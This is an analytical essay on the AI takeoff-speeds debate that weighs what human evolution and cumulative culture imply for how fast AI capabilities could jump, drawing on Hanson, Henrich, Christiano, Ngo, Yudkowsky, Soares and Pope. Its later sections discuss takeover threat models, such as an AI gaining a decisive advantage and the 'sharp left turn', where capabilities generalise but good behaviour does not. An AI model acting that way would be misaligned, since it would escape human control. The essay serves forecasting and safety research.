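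Growth may not have had separate modes at all. Open Philanthropy describes growth that has accelerated more or less continuously, with the economy tending to double faster as it gets larger. Hanson's curves fit the data much more closely than a simple curve like this, with an average error of 1.7 percent against 10 percent, but they also have many more adjustable numbers. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, someone who had built a rival model conceded that the data may be too poor for us to learn more from sophisticated mathematics than from verbal argument.

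Yudkowsky's more basic objection was that putting human brains, farming and industry into one category came close to assuming Hanson's conclusion. Human brains running at the same speed produced every later growth rate, so a trend in those rates might not continue once a much faster kind of mind arrived. Population figures can also fail to reflect real improvements. If a new type of wolf hunts 20 percent better but needs 10 percent more food, the same territory will end up with fewer wolves. Hanson replied that economists had tested his categories on many cases, whereas Yudkowsky had invented his own. Even so, Hanson saw a 25 to 50 percent chance that the series would not continue.

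### Faster growth across a whole economy

Hanson explained what this implies for AI in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article from 2008. It uses rounder figures, with doubling times of about 250,000, 900 and 15 years. The economy doubled nine times under foraging and seven times under farming, and had already doubled ten times under industry, so another transition might be overdue. If growth sped up by a similar factor, the world economy would double every week to every month. (Dividing 15 years by the article's own factors of 60 and 250 actually gives three months and three weeks. The shorter range matches the 6.3-year doubling time in the earlier paper.)

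Hanson's figures imply change much faster than a slow shift over decades. If the transition were as gradual as the industrial revolution, he writes, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from trend. It might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. Hanson therefore accepts that growth could jump, but he disputes that one machine would make the jump alone.

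Hanson argues that a large improvement to one part of a system usually improves the whole only a little. Doubling a computer's speed, for example, barely changes the experience of writing a letter. The world economy has more interacting parts than any other human system, so it should improve the most smoothly. Even a revolution in manufacturing wouldn't change its growth rate much, because manufacturing makes up less than a tenth of the American economy. Human labour is the exception, since about two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages.

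If machines could do most mental work as well as people, economic growth would accelerate even if the machines never became cleverer, because factories could produce new workers much faster than families can raise them. The cost of those workers would fall with the cost of computing, and wider use of computers would lead to further improvements in computers. In 2008 Hanson expected the first such machines to be emulations, detailed computer copies of particular human brains. AI has since advanced through trained neural networks instead, but this part of his argument applies to any cheap machines that can replace most human labour.

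Hanson thought that whether one project could take a commanding lead depends on how easily others can learn from it. During the debate, he said the gap between the winner and everyone else is wider when success depends on a few crucial choices and when early wins make later ones easier. It is narrower when competitors buy parts from each other, follow common standards and find out about each other's work. He thought information was much "leakier" by the time of farming and industry than when humans first appeared.

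### How better copying starts accumulation

Hanson says that culture has a threshold but doesn't work out why. A simple calculation helps explain it. Suppose each generation learns a technique from the previous one and succeeds with probability *p*. On average, the chain breaks at learner number 1/(1 − *p*). That is the tenth learner at 90 percent reliability, the twentieth at 95 percent and the hundredth at 99 percent, so raising reliability from 90 to 95 percent doubles the average life of the technique.

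Accumulation depends on whether a group improves a technique before losing it. If someone improves it about once in 15 generations, a group that passes it on with 90 percent reliability each generation will probably lose it first. With 95 percent reliability, the improvement will probably come first, and the next generation can build on it.

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, used population size to explain a loss of technology in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia at the end of the last ice age. Over the next 8,000 years or so, Tasmanians appear to have lost technologies including bone tools, cold-weather clothing, nets, barbed spears and boomerangs.

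In Henrich's model, everyone in a population of *N* tries to copy its most skilled member. Copying is difficult, so a typical learner ends up worse than the expert by an amount *α*. Results also vary, to an extent measured by *β*, and through luck or experiment a few learners do better than the expert. One of them becomes the expert for the next generation. The average level of skill changes in each generation by

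−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*).

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from having many learners, since a larger group is more likely to include someone who does exceptionally well. The number 0.577 is Euler's constant, which comes from the lopsided bell curve that Henrich assumes for learners' results. Skill grows only if *N* is larger than e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577). When *α* is seven times *β*, this critical population is about 616 people, and about one learner in 1,100 surpasses the expert. When *α* is six times *β*, the critical population falls to about 227, and about one learner in 400 surpasses the expert. The next table gives the change in skill per generation, in units of *β*.

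| Population | *α*/*β* = 7 | *α*/*β* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.8 | −0.8 |
| 300 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| 1,000 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| 10,000 | +2.8 | +3.8 |

For a group of 300, slightly better learning turns a steady loss of skill into steady growth. Over enough generations, this would be the difference between a species with a few simple tools and one with growing technology. For a group of 10,000, the same improvement makes progress about a third faster. So a small improvement in learning has a dramatic effect only in populations near the threshold between losing and gaining skill.

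The model also explains why the Tasmanians did not lose everything. *Chapter 13 Demography*, a textbook treatment, notes that the same process can improve simple skills while complex ones decay, because simple skills are easier to copy and so have a lower *α*. *Model 9*, a tutorial that rebuilds Henrich's model, adds that small populations are more likely to lose traits by chance.

Critics have questioned both the model's assumptions and its fit with the evidence. The model assumes that everyone can identify the best practitioner and learn from them. If people learn only within their own band, the relevant *N* is the size of the band, and 100 isolated bands of 100 people would lose skills just as a single band would. The model also places no upper limit on how far a lucky learner can surpass the expert. If learners could at best match the expert, skill would never rise at any population size.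 Some archaeologists argue that population size doesn't explain past changes in cultural complexity. In Tasmania, for example, a change in climate or diet might have made some tools less useful. Defenders of the model reply that these critics overlook evidence that larger populations innovate more and that population size is linked to the complexity of languages.

Most of these criticisms concern the role of population size, but Hanson's explanation doesn't depend entirely on it. The calculation about chains of learners doesn't include *N*, and it shows how a modest gain in reliability could start accumulation. Both calculations show that what a species can do may change greatly without a great change in its members' intelligence, but neither shows that humans crossed a threshold in this way.

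### Yudkowsky's reply about one-time gains

If humans gained most of their power by crossing a threshold into cumulative culture, an AI might have no similar gain left to make. Yudkowsky takes this objection seriously in his 2013 report. He compares the human advantage to an investment portfolio that returned 20 percent. If more of that return came from stocks, less of it came from bonds. Likewise, the more we attribute the Moon landing to writing and a large population, the less we can attribute it to better brains.

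His first reply is that culture and individual intelligence depend on each other. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, he writes, they would probably not understand linear algebra after a million years. The difference in individual intelligence may start out small, since young children outdo apes mainly at learning from others, but cumulative culture would do little for a species that couldn't understand what it had accumulated.

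Yudkowsky then supposes that the threshold is real and asks how far past it humans are. People communicate slowly, and every child has to start learning from scratch. AIs could make thousands of copies of their best scientist and pass complete skills to one another. Humans might be only 1 percent as far past the threshold as such AIs would be.

He also gives the best answer to this, which is that the first 1 percent of sharing may be worth more than all the rest. A thousand creatures that share a little of what they know might outcompete a hundred million that share nothing, but that doesn't mean a thousand perfect sharers would outcompete a hundred million people who already share a little.

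We can apply Henrich's formula to this example, although he didn't design it for AI. If *α* is seven times *β*, a hundred million people gain about 12 units of skill per generation. A thousand AIs that copy perfectly have an *α* of zero and gain only about 7.5. But a generation in the model is just one round of copying, so the AIs would move ahead if each of their rounds took less than about 60 percent as long as a human one. Software can copy a skill in far less time than a person needs to learn it. This assumes that AIs find improvements as readily in each round as people do. If improvements depend on slow physical experiments, faster copying will help much less.

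Yudkowsky argues in reply that if speech had brought nearly all the available gains from communication, the printing press should have added little, yet the industrial revolution came after it. Hanson's growth modes support Yudkowsky's point, because in them industry accelerated growth by about as much as the arrival of humans did. So a gain of that size has happened more than once since people began to talk, though nobody knows how much printing contributed.

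A related claim is that humans have crossed a threshold of generality and can now understand anything that any mind could. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, describes conceptual understanding as a step from zero to one. Biologists have already worked out the basic history of life, for example, so nobody can discover it again. In support, Vinding cites Hanson, who rejects the idea that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, because people already have an abstract understanding of how minds work and goldfish have none.

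Yudkowsky finds this claim much weaker than the one about communication. Many people try to learn linear algebra and fail. With unlimited time and paper, such a person could carry out by hand a computer program that simulated John von Neumann, but would still not understand linear algebra. Yudkowsky grants that people seem able to understand every future technology they can currently imagine. But this is weak evidence, because people would not imagine a technology that was beyond human understanding.

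Hanson ends by accepting that our ancestors may have crossed important thresholds. He doubts that such a young species is already 99 percent of the way past them, and he doubts even more that there are none left to cross. An AI might do things people can't, such as add hardware to its own mind, rewrite its own program or carry out long chains of reasoning without error. This makes further thresholds plausible, but it doesn't show that crossing one would have as large an effect as the human transition did.

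### A jump in culture instead of brains

The cultural account is consistent with part of the original argument. If slightly better learning started cumulative culture, then a small change in the design of a mind did lead to an enormous change in power, although it took a long time and many people. Henrich has since suggested that the change was so rare because a larger brain is worth having only if there is plenty of useful knowledge to learn, and a species can build up that knowledge only if it already has capable brains. He speculates that living on the ground helped our ancestors escape this trap by freeing their hands and bringing them together in larger groups. After that, culture and brains could each favour the growth of the other.

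Hanson's account weakens the argument that a single AI will leap ahead because of a better design. The first humans with cumulative culture had no competitors who already had it. An AI trained on human writing starts with much of what people have accumulated, and it enters an economy already far above the threshold for cumulative culture. If it learns slightly better than a person, it will be valuable to that economy but will have no obvious way to outgrow the whole of it. Pope adds that the human jump came from no longer losing most of what each generation learned, and that AI developers have no comparable way to repeat that gain.

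Yudkowsky pointed out during the 2008 debate that a separate jump would be more likely if AIs began to accumulate knowledge among themselves in a form that people couldn't use. People can copy a new farming method, but they can't install a better algorithm in their brains, so the barrier between AIs and humans would resemble the one between humans and chimpanzees. Hanson then asked why one AI's discoveries wouldn't soon spread to other AIs. If they did, AIs as a group might pull ahead of people without any single AI taking control. For one system to pull ahead of everyone, its discoveries would have to be hard for rival developers to copy. Human evolution provides little evidence about that, because a biological barrier held back the chimpanzees.

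## Christiano's case that evolution was selecting for something else

Astral Codex Ten describes Christiano as taking over from Hanson as the main defender of gradual progress with his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Christiano's objection to the argument from evolution doesn't depend on whether Hanson or Yudkowsky is right about what made humans powerful. He points out that chimpanzees did not leave more offspring by designing machines, doing science or building up knowledge over generations, so natural selection could have missed simple changes that would have made them much better at all three. AI developers deliberately pursue these abilities, so they should find the equivalent changes early, while their systems are still weak.

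### Power as a side effect

Christiano's general case for a slow takeoff is that a worse version of a machine is easier to build than a better one, and a somewhat worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as great an effect on the world. He thinks the history of technology supports this well, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Human evolution is the best counterargument he knows of. A chimpanzee resembles a somewhat worse human, yet it has hardly any effect on the world. If AI passed through a similar stage, people would get little use from it before the powerful version arrived.

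Christiano answers that chimpanzees are nearly useless because selection did little to reward usefulness. In a passage reprinted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he writes that the task a chimpanzee faces is largely independent of the abilities that give humans their advantage. The two overlap enough for humans to have evolved, but so little that we should not be surprised if simple changes to a chimpanzee would make it far better at designing tools or learning from others.

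Christiano gives two reasons why selection could miss such changes. It can't look ahead, and it acts on individuals, who gain hardly anything from passing knowledge to the next generation even when the group gains a great deal. Suppose a mutation makes an animal a better teacher, which helps the group greatly over time but gives the teacher an advantage of only 0.03 percent. According to the formulas in Yudkowsky's 2013 report, the mutation would have a 0.06 percent chance of spreading to everyone in a population of 500,000. Spreading that far would take about 2.2 million years, a hundred times as long as for a mutation with an advantage of 3 percent.

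The traits that selection favours can also change quickly when a species or its surroundings change. An ability that gave no advantage for millions of years may start to give a large one, and it may then improve fast because all the easy improvements are still available. Christiano infers that evolution makes steady progress on reproductive success, the narrow measure it is optimizing, but can make sudden progress on any other measure. He regards the dominance of human groups over chimpanzee groups as close to an accident.

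Christiano grants that something similar often happens during the training of a single neural network, but he argues that it won't happen to AI as a whole, because developers will want useful systems throughout. An AI at the same stage of development as a chimpanzee would therefore look nothing like a chimpanzee. If general ability is valuable, its designers will have given up speed or low cost to get that ability as early as possible. He thinks such a system would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else if it had appeared in 2018.

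### AI Impacts' version and its open questions

AI Impacts published a shorter version of the objection on 23 February 2018, the day before Christiano's essay appeared. Katja Grace (2018) wrote in *Will AI see sudden progress?* that the debate had changed few minds over the years. She hoped a written summary would help, because much of the evidence seemed to exist only in private conversations.

AI Impacts says natural selection was optimizing for the short-term ability to prosper physically and socially. By that standard, humans may not exceed earlier hominins by more than those hominins exceeded less well-adapted animals. *Chimpanzee material culture*, a study of what ape tool use implies about human evolution, offers some support, describing the technological gap between chimpanzees and hunter-gatherers as "surprisingly narrow", at least for getting food. Population estimates also support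 this view. Our ancestors' brains were at least twice the size of a chimpanzee's 750,000 years ago, but Hanson estimates that only about half a million people were alive then. Most population growth came with farming and industry, far too late to have guided the evolution of the brain.

AI Impacts concludes that selection for human-like success could probably have produced creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains and abilities only somewhat worse than ours. It gives a similar answer to the argument from brain size. If adding hardware were such a cheap way to improve AI, developers would already be using a lot of it. A jump would require the opportunity to appear suddenly, for instance because someone had just discovered the right algorithm.

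Christiano says that usefulness should rise smoothly if people aim at it, and AI Impacts illustrates why with a hypothetical example. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets travelled at just over 500 metres per second, and existing guns fired at 100, manufacturers would want to develop the faster gun even if it cost nearly a hundred times as much to produce. Bullet speed might jump, but the new gun would be so much more expensive that value for money would not. AI Impacts presents this as a theoretical argument and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it. Nuclear weapons seem to fit, since they brought a leap in explosive power per unit of mass but not obviously in cost-effectiveness. The argument also assumes that manufacturers know about the threshold before they reach it, and later critics of Christiano doubt that AI developers will have that kind of knowledge.

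AI Impacts considered the argument from human evolution weak, but it listed three questions whose answers could make the argument compelling:

- Are individual humans radically better than apes on particular measures of cognitive ability, and could evolution have been optimizing for those measures, perhaps indirectly?
- How likely is it that individual ability explains human success, compared with a new ability to share innovations?
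- How does brain size relate, in numbers, to intelligence or to particular important skills?

Christiano's case is most vulnerable on the question of individual ability, because his explanation fails for any ability that selection had favoured in apes all along but that humans have far more of. So far the comparisons support him, because young children outdo apes mainly at learning from others, which is the sort of skill he thinks selection neglected. But biologists disagree about the role of individual ability in human success. Stout and Hecht (2017) describe two rival kinds of explanation for why human culture became so complex, one of which mainly credits greater individual intelligence.

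### Cliffs and slopes

Yudkowsky first responded to the AI Impacts catalogue in 2018, in a comment reprinted in *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, an online discussion from 2019. He was puzzled about why it mattered that evolution wasn't trying to produce scientists and engineers, since hominins still got better at science and engineering very quickly.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, an early reply to Christiano, develops this complaint into an argument. Possible designs for a mind can be pictured as points on a map, where the height of the ground is each design's ability. Evolution crosses the map in small steps, so if ability rose suddenly, the ground must contain a cliff, whatever selection was favouring at the time. A developer who always looks for the steepest way up is more likely to reach a cliff than someone who wanders at random. The essay also questions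 whether developers aim at intelligence itself, since they had mostly worked with narrow substitutes for it.

A reader defended Christiano in the comments, arguing that if selection for general intelligence began very late, intelligence could have improved gradually at an ordinary pace. The rise would look abrupt only because evolution hadn't been selecting for it before. This seems a better reading of the fossil record. Six million years left time for many small improvements, and we can't see how much ability any single mutation added. A long series of small but rapid improvements would leave the same fossils as a sudden jump.

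Soares's version of the worry doesn't require a literal break in any curve of improvement. In a conversation reprinted in the same 2019 discussion, he expects different groups to build AI in different ways, each with its own curve. Some of those curves will be extremely steep when a new design first starts working. Google's search engine presumably improved that steeply as it went from not working to working a little. The AI company DeepMind made its game-playing program AlphaZero by rebuilding the design of its predecessor, AlphaGo, rather than just training AlphaGo more. AlphaZero learned without sudden leaps, but much faster than AlphaGo. Grace replied that the word "discontinuity" was already supposed to cover one system doing much better than the previous one. Christiano's argument is weaker here than against the chimpanzee comparison, because developers can't compare the usefulness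 of designs that don't work yet.

Differences among people raise another difficulty for Christiano's argument. A reading group whose notes appear in the 2019 discussion thought the gap between Einstein and a person of very low ability was a stronger argument for a fast takeoff than the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Both people belong to the same species, so evolution can't have been selecting for something different in each. Christiano, who had been asked a similar question about von Neumann, thought his argument still applied but was somewhat weaker, because selection came closer to favouring technological ability in humans than in chimpanzees.

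Christiano used half-marathon finishing times to estimate that someone as exceptional at running as von Neumann was at thinking would be about 50 percent faster than normal. The land speed record took roughly eight years to improve by that much. If computing improves ten times as fast as older industries, AI might go from an average person's level to von Neumann's in a little under a year. Christiano did not trust the analogy much, but it gives an idea of how fast his "slow" takeoff could be.

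### Whether apes could have had culture

The fullest critique of Christiano's argument is *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. It divides the argument into two questions: whether any simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and whether people will continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to their AIs. Ngo puts the probability of a yes at 50 percent for the first and 30 percent for the second. He focuses on culture because intellectual work depends heavily on absorbing what others know.

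Ngo thinks that chimpanzees have fairly good general cognitive skills, such as memory, and fairly good social skills, such as reading emotions. He thinks they seriously lack cultural skills, which for him include language, imitation and teaching. No animal besides humans has even a primitive language, although parrots have no physical difficulty forming words. Ngo offers three explanations and estimates how likely each is to be the most important.

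| Why other species lack advanced cultural skills | Ngo's credence | What it would imply for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The skills are not very useful without near-human general and social skills | 40% | Abilities could suddenly become valuable as other abilities improve |
| Selection doesn't directly favour them | 45% | Christiano's account of the human jump is right |
| They are too complex to acquire without near-human general and social skills | 15% | Important abilities could arrive fast once a system has the prerequisites |

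To support the view that culture isn't useful enough at first, Ngo points out that slightly more reliable copying makes techniques last much longer. He also cites Robin Dunbar's research, which suggests that brains grew because our ancestors had to manage larger social groups, and culture may be worth much more in a large group. A reader of the essay objected that some skills are easier to pass on than others. For example, catching a fish is easier to imitate than building a house. Each skill might have its own sharp threshold, but as learning improved, a species would cross those thresholds one after another, so the number of skills it could keep would rise gradually. Ngo thought this was a good point, but he expected reliable copying to matter more when some skills depend on others.

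The explanation that supports Christiano's case is that selection didn't favour culture directly. Language is useless without a listener, so a single mutant gains little from it. Listeners also risk being lied to, and speakers may help others and get nothing in return. But Ngo notes that many kinds of altruism have overcome the same obstacles, often by starting among relatives, and that chimpanzees and other animals do behave altruistically. If early culture would have helped them more than this altruism does, its absence is hard to explain. Ngo still considers this explanation the most likely, because he finds it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

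Chimpanzees do have some culture, though. *Chimpanzee material culture* argues that they meet the definitions of culture anthropologists devised for humans, and that their surroundings don't fully explain why different communities have different sets of tools. So selection did produce some culture in apes, but we need to explain why it did not accumulate.

Ngo finds it hardest to judge whether culture was too complex for apes. Grammar, which lets people put one phrase inside another, might have required elaborate new machinery, or it might reflect a way of thinking that our ancestors already had. Human infants' ability to learn language certainly looks sophisticated. If it depended on earlier selection for general cognitive skills, chimpanzees could not easily have acquired it. In that case, AI developers who aimed at usefulness from the start might still see an important skill appear rapidly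 once the abilities it depends on were in place.

These percentages are, as Ngo says, very rough, and there may be no good way to improve them. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a later essay, points out that human genes have been evolving for something like ten thousand generations in a world shaped by culture. Children's capacity to absorb knowledge, for example, might have started cumulative culture, or it might have evolved afterwards because there was so much to learn. We can't tell which by studying living people. Ngo's two leading explanations are only five percentage points apart, and one supports Christiano while the other supports his opponents, so on Ngo's figures the human jump provides little guidance about who is right.

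### Whether developers will overlook something similar

Christiano's argument also fails if AI researchers spend a long time overlooking a simple way to make their systems much more useful. Ngo thinks they could. The field dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early type in their book *Perceptrons*, and other sciences have made similar mistakes. He doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted that it could make chimpanzees enormously fitter. AI researchers at least have the human example to copy, but so far they have learned little from it about how intelligence works.

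Christiano could reply that people in every field overlook ideas, but AI Impacts found few large discontinuities in the history of technology. Ngo answers that AI is unusual because a training process does most of the design and people contribute only at a high level. Progress therefore depends heavily on computing power, which grows whether or not anyone has a good idea. This matters because insight and computing power might be substitutes or complements.

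If ability is the sum of insights and computing power, an insight worth 10 units adds 10 whenever someone finds it, and this gain becomes less noticeable as computing power steadily grows. If ability is their product, an insight that doubles it adds 10 units to a system that already has 10, and 1,000 units to one that has 1,000, so the longer researchers overlook the insight, the bigger the jump when they find it. Ngo guesses, with little confidence, that AI used to resemble the sum, when programs relied on specialised human knowledge, and has become more like the product. He would look for historical parallels in fields where a key resource was rapidly becoming cheaper, such as those that use DNA sequencing, and give less weight to technology in general.

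Ngo also worries that developers may know which abilities they want but be unable to train for them directly, because good feedback is hard to provide or the right environments are hard to build. They may instead train systems on whatever is easy to measure and seems to require intelligence, and hope that the resulting skills carry over to other tasks. Ngo gives GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as an example. The most valuable abilities would then be by-products of training, much as the human ability to do science was a by-product of evolution.

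This objection is serious because Christiano's whole argument rests on what the optimization is aimed at. But AI development has two levels of selection. Training adjusts a model to predict text or pass tests, and developers then decide which models and methods to keep, largely by how useful they turn out to be. Evolution had no equivalent of the developers. Christiano's point about the field as a whole concerns the developers' choices, which would go wrong in the same way only if developers misjudged usefulness too. They can do so when nobody tests for an ability. Ngo expects mismatches between training targets and what people want to become a greater problem as systems grow more sophisticated, though he concedes that they hadn't yet affected the field as a whole.

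In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, one reader multiplied Ngo's probabilities for the two questions. If Christiano needs a yes to both, his argument holds with a probability of 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 percent, which leaves an 85 percent chance that Yudkowsky is right about the human case. The reader wondered why Ngo had nevertheless moved only slightly towards a fast takeoff. Ngo answered that his essay was a reply to a reply to one supporting example for a general claim, and that with each level he became less confident that people were still arguing about the right thing. The multiplication assumes that the two answers are independent, but Ngo told other readers that the questions are closely linked.

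Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, thought that Ngo had asked the wrong question about animals. He wrote that simple changes could of course give apes culture, since humans would otherwise have been unlikely to evolve. Ngo explained that by "simple" he meant changes that perhaps 100,000 years of moderately strong selection for early culture could produce, without any increase in brain size or social skill.

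Shah's more basic objection was to the idea that evolution had overlooked something. He compared evolution to a physics student who one day needs abstract algebra and learns it unusually fast because of years of practice with mathematics. On a graph of skill in algebra, the student's progress looks discontinuous. It would be odd to blame this on an oversight in how the student learned algebra, because the student was trying to learn physics. Similarly, selection favoured whatever left more offspring, and Shah asked whether a monkey with a little culture would have had more children. He thought that even developers as clumsy as natural selection would make continuous progress if they kept judging their systems by usefulness. In his view, better understanding is at least as likely as ignorance to cause jumps, because it leads to fundamental discoveries such as the one behind nuclear weapons.

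Shah is right that Christiano's argument is about what evolution was selecting for, not how well it selected. But selecting for the right thing doesn't guarantee smooth progress. Ngo imagines someone breeding monkeys for many generations, always choosing those that seem to be getting closest to a technological civilisation. Christiano would presumably expect the monkeys to progress much more steadily than our ancestors did, and Shah agrees, provided the breeder can reward early signs of intelligence or culture. Ngo leans slightly towards thinking that their progress would be about as abrupt as ours. If he is right, aiming at usefulness won't smooth out AI development either, even though Christiano has correctly described what happened to chimpanzees.

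### Yudkowsky's reply in 2021

Yudkowsky answered Christiano at length in September 2021, first in written comments on *Takeoff speeds* and then in conversation with him. He says that chimpanzees are useless because they aren't general. Building a nuclear plant takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else that no animal's ancestors practised, so selection could not have trained a species for each of them separately. Yet brains selected for chipping hand axes, making water pouches and outwitting other people could do all of it. Whatever evolution was optimizing, a small addition to an ape's brain let it solve a far wider range of problems, so the space of possible designs contains small changes with very wide effects.

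This shows that such changes exist, but Christiano had already allowed for them, and Shah took them for granted. The two sides differ over when AI developers will find one. Animal brains had been evolving for hundreds of millions of years before such a change occurred. Christiano expects developers to find one while their systems are much cruder, so he expects the first general AI to be weak. Yudkowsky grants that progress should look at least somewhat different when people aim at generality, and he calls an early, weak form of generality very plausible.

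His best reply is that this doesn't add much time. A developer who sees an exciting result can run the same system with 100 times as much computing power, which evolution could never do with a brain. And even a crude general AI may already be far better than early humans at some things, such as writing code. Christiano could point out that a hundredfold increase is fewer than seven doublings, and that developers will sell useful systems at the sizes in between. But they may go through those sizes in much less than the four years his definition of a slow takeoff requires.

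Yudkowsky also attacks what he sees as the intuition behind the whole essay, that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology should have at least 10 percent of the impact. No earlier company had 95 percent of the ideas behind Amazon and a tenth of its market value. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated leading human players at Go, shared nearly all its basic components with earlier AI systems and still broke the trend in playing strength. These examples refute any general rule that similar ingredients produce similar effects. Christiano replied that his claim was about performance and that he had no strong view about shares of technology. He thought earlier systems could do practically the same things as the decisive system, but more slowly. If one AI can improve itself explosively within a day, another should have been able to do so within a month, years earlier. He thought jumps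 like AlphaGo's happen when a large laboratory takes over a problem from individual programmers, and that they are worth only a few years of progress.

An unfinished AI also differs from an unfinished animal, which must feed and defend itself with whatever abilities it has. As *Continuing the takeoffs debate* notes, people can supply the abilities that an AI lacks. Suppose a job has 20 equally long steps and an AI does 19 of them almost instantly. A person who does the remaining step can finish about 20 times as many jobs. So an AI with most of the necessary abilities could have a large effect, even though a chimpanzee with most of ours does not. Yudkowsky doubts that such partnerships are typical, since cars did not need horses for long and Go programs do not need human partners. He also expects regulation to keep weaker AI from transforming the economy, whatever it is able to do. That would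 make takeoff fast by Christiano's economic test, but for reasons unrelated to human evolution.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what happened when human culture overtook genetic evolution. Christiano expects AI to take over the work of improving AI when it becomes about as fast at it as human researchers. He compared expecting it to be vastly faster from the start to predicting that cultural evolution would be infinitely fast as soon as it overtook genes. Yudkowsky asked exactly when hominin intelligence had been just as fast as evolution. One possible answer is the foraging era. In his work on growth modes, Hanson estimates that the foraging economy doubled every 224,000 years, about as long as a gene with an advantage of 0.3 percent takes to spread. If so, early human culture changed the world no faster than genes did, which supports Christiano, but the estimate rests on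 very few data points.

Yudkowsky accused Christiano of arguing from ignorance. Christiano says that the human jump happened under different conditions, and then, according to Yudkowsky, returns to his assumption that progress is smooth by default. Yudkowsky thinks a proper reply would describe how ability depends on the effort invested and show why that relationship should be smooth for AI when it wasn't for hominins. Christiano considers the difference in what was being optimized a simpler explanation of the human case than some peculiarity of intelligence. He argues that the prior probability of this explanation limits how much anyone should learn from that case. Fisher and Severini (2025) conclude in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent debates about the future of AI are mostly philosophical disagreements about the history of technology, and less about the technologies themselves, which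 fits this part of the exchange well. Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding predictions on which they differed, though they later made a bet about mathematics.

Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to a concrete disagreement when they discussed investment. Yudkowsky argued that gradual progress requires everyone to know where the valuable discoveries are, so that nobody can spend a billion dollars on the crucial approach before someone else has spent a hundred million on it. But he thinks inventions often come from places where few people were investing, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first nuclear reactor did. Ngo raised the same doubt about simple ideas that nobody pursues. Human evolution can't resolve it, because natural selection didn't involve investors guessing where to look.

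Christiano expected trillions of dollars to go into AI before it became dangerous, which would leave few cheap and important discoveries for a newcomer to make. He said he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if total spending on research had reached only about $100 billion and then risen to $1 trillion in a single year.

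## The sharp left turn and the claim that evolution is no evidence

Yudkowsky's early argument relied heavily on an AI improving its own program. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares keeps the comparison with human origins but does not rely on self-improvement. He expects that some team will eventually train an AI whose abilities extend far beyond anything it practised, so that it can master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less alone. This is the sharp left turn. Soares adds that the AI's abilities will carry over to new situations but its good behaviour will not.

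Soares argues that humans went through something similar, because they reached the Moon without natural selection first weeding out bad rocket engineers for many generations. Some of his critics expect a slightly weaker AI to come first and preserve the balance of power. Soares answers that humans made the trends in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity among animals rise sharply.

He expects AI to follow because useful ways of thinking have a common structure. Training on many different tasks teaches the same general lessons about how to form accurate beliefs and choose effective actions, much as the same rules of arithmetic apply to counting anything. Natural selection produced general intelligence without foresight, so a developer who pushes a system far enough should produce it too. The system needn't redesign itself, since people are far more capable than other animals even though they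 can't rewrite their own brains.

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits*, a follow-up from the same year, Soares connects the turn with culture. Much of what people can do today is recorded in textbooks rather than genes. Similarly, he expects many of an AI's gains to come outside gradient descent, the training method that repeatedly makes small corrections to a neural network's internal numbers. The AI would pick up knowledge and methods by using its abilities, and each gain would make the next one easier.

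People had roughly modern brains for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone flew, so the sharp upturns in airspeed and altitude came from accumulated knowledge. An AI's capabilities would jump for the same reason only if it, too, had been learning a great deal that it couldn't keep.

Soares concedes that his view is awkward to test. Most of the early warnings he expects have already appeared, so people who are sceptical now may stay sceptical until it is too late. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AIs that pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, though he can't say in advance which levels.

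### Pope's explanation of the human jump

Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the human jump had a specific cause that AI development lacks. The essay won first prize in an Open Philanthropy contest for arguments about AI.

Pope distinguishes two processes that run at very different speeds. An animal's brain learns throughout its life, while natural selection changes the genes of the species slightly in each generation. Everything the animal has learned is lost when it dies, because its offspring inherit only genes. Humans also passed part of their learning directly to the next generation, which could then start from a better position.

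A rough calculation suggests how much learning this released. If a brain updates twice a second over a 20-year generation, it makes about 1.2 billion updates while natural selection makes one. Even if culture preserves only a ten-thousandth of what people learn, about 120,000 updates remain per generation, so Pope concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

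On this account, human brains gradually became better at learning over a long time, with no large, sudden jump. This mattered little as long as each generation's knowledge disappeared. Once knowledge could accumulate, the ability to learn that brains already had began to have an effect.

AI developers have never wasted learning on this scale. To copy evolution, they would have to train millions of small models for billions of steps each, delete them all, slightly change the design and start again. Instead, they use most of their computing power to train one large model, and what it learns is stored directly in its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Pope doubts that all the tuning of OpenAI's GPT-4 took as much computing power as the final training run. OpenAI had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the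 computing power.

Developers do discard earlier training effort, because they usually train each new generation of models from scratch. Pope replies that each generation also uses far more computing power than the last. If it uses ten times as much, all the earlier generations together used only 11 percent as much as the newest one, so recovering that effort would bring a modest gain. With a threefold increase, the figure is 50 percent. Both are far smaller than the backlog that opened up for human culture.

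Pope compares natural selection to a car company whose insane managers fit landmines as hubcaps. Its cars sometimes explode, but other manufacturers can't infer anything about their own cars from that. He thinks that if we know why human capabilities jumped, and the reason doesn't apply to AI, evolution should have no influence on forecasts of AI progress, even as an illustration.

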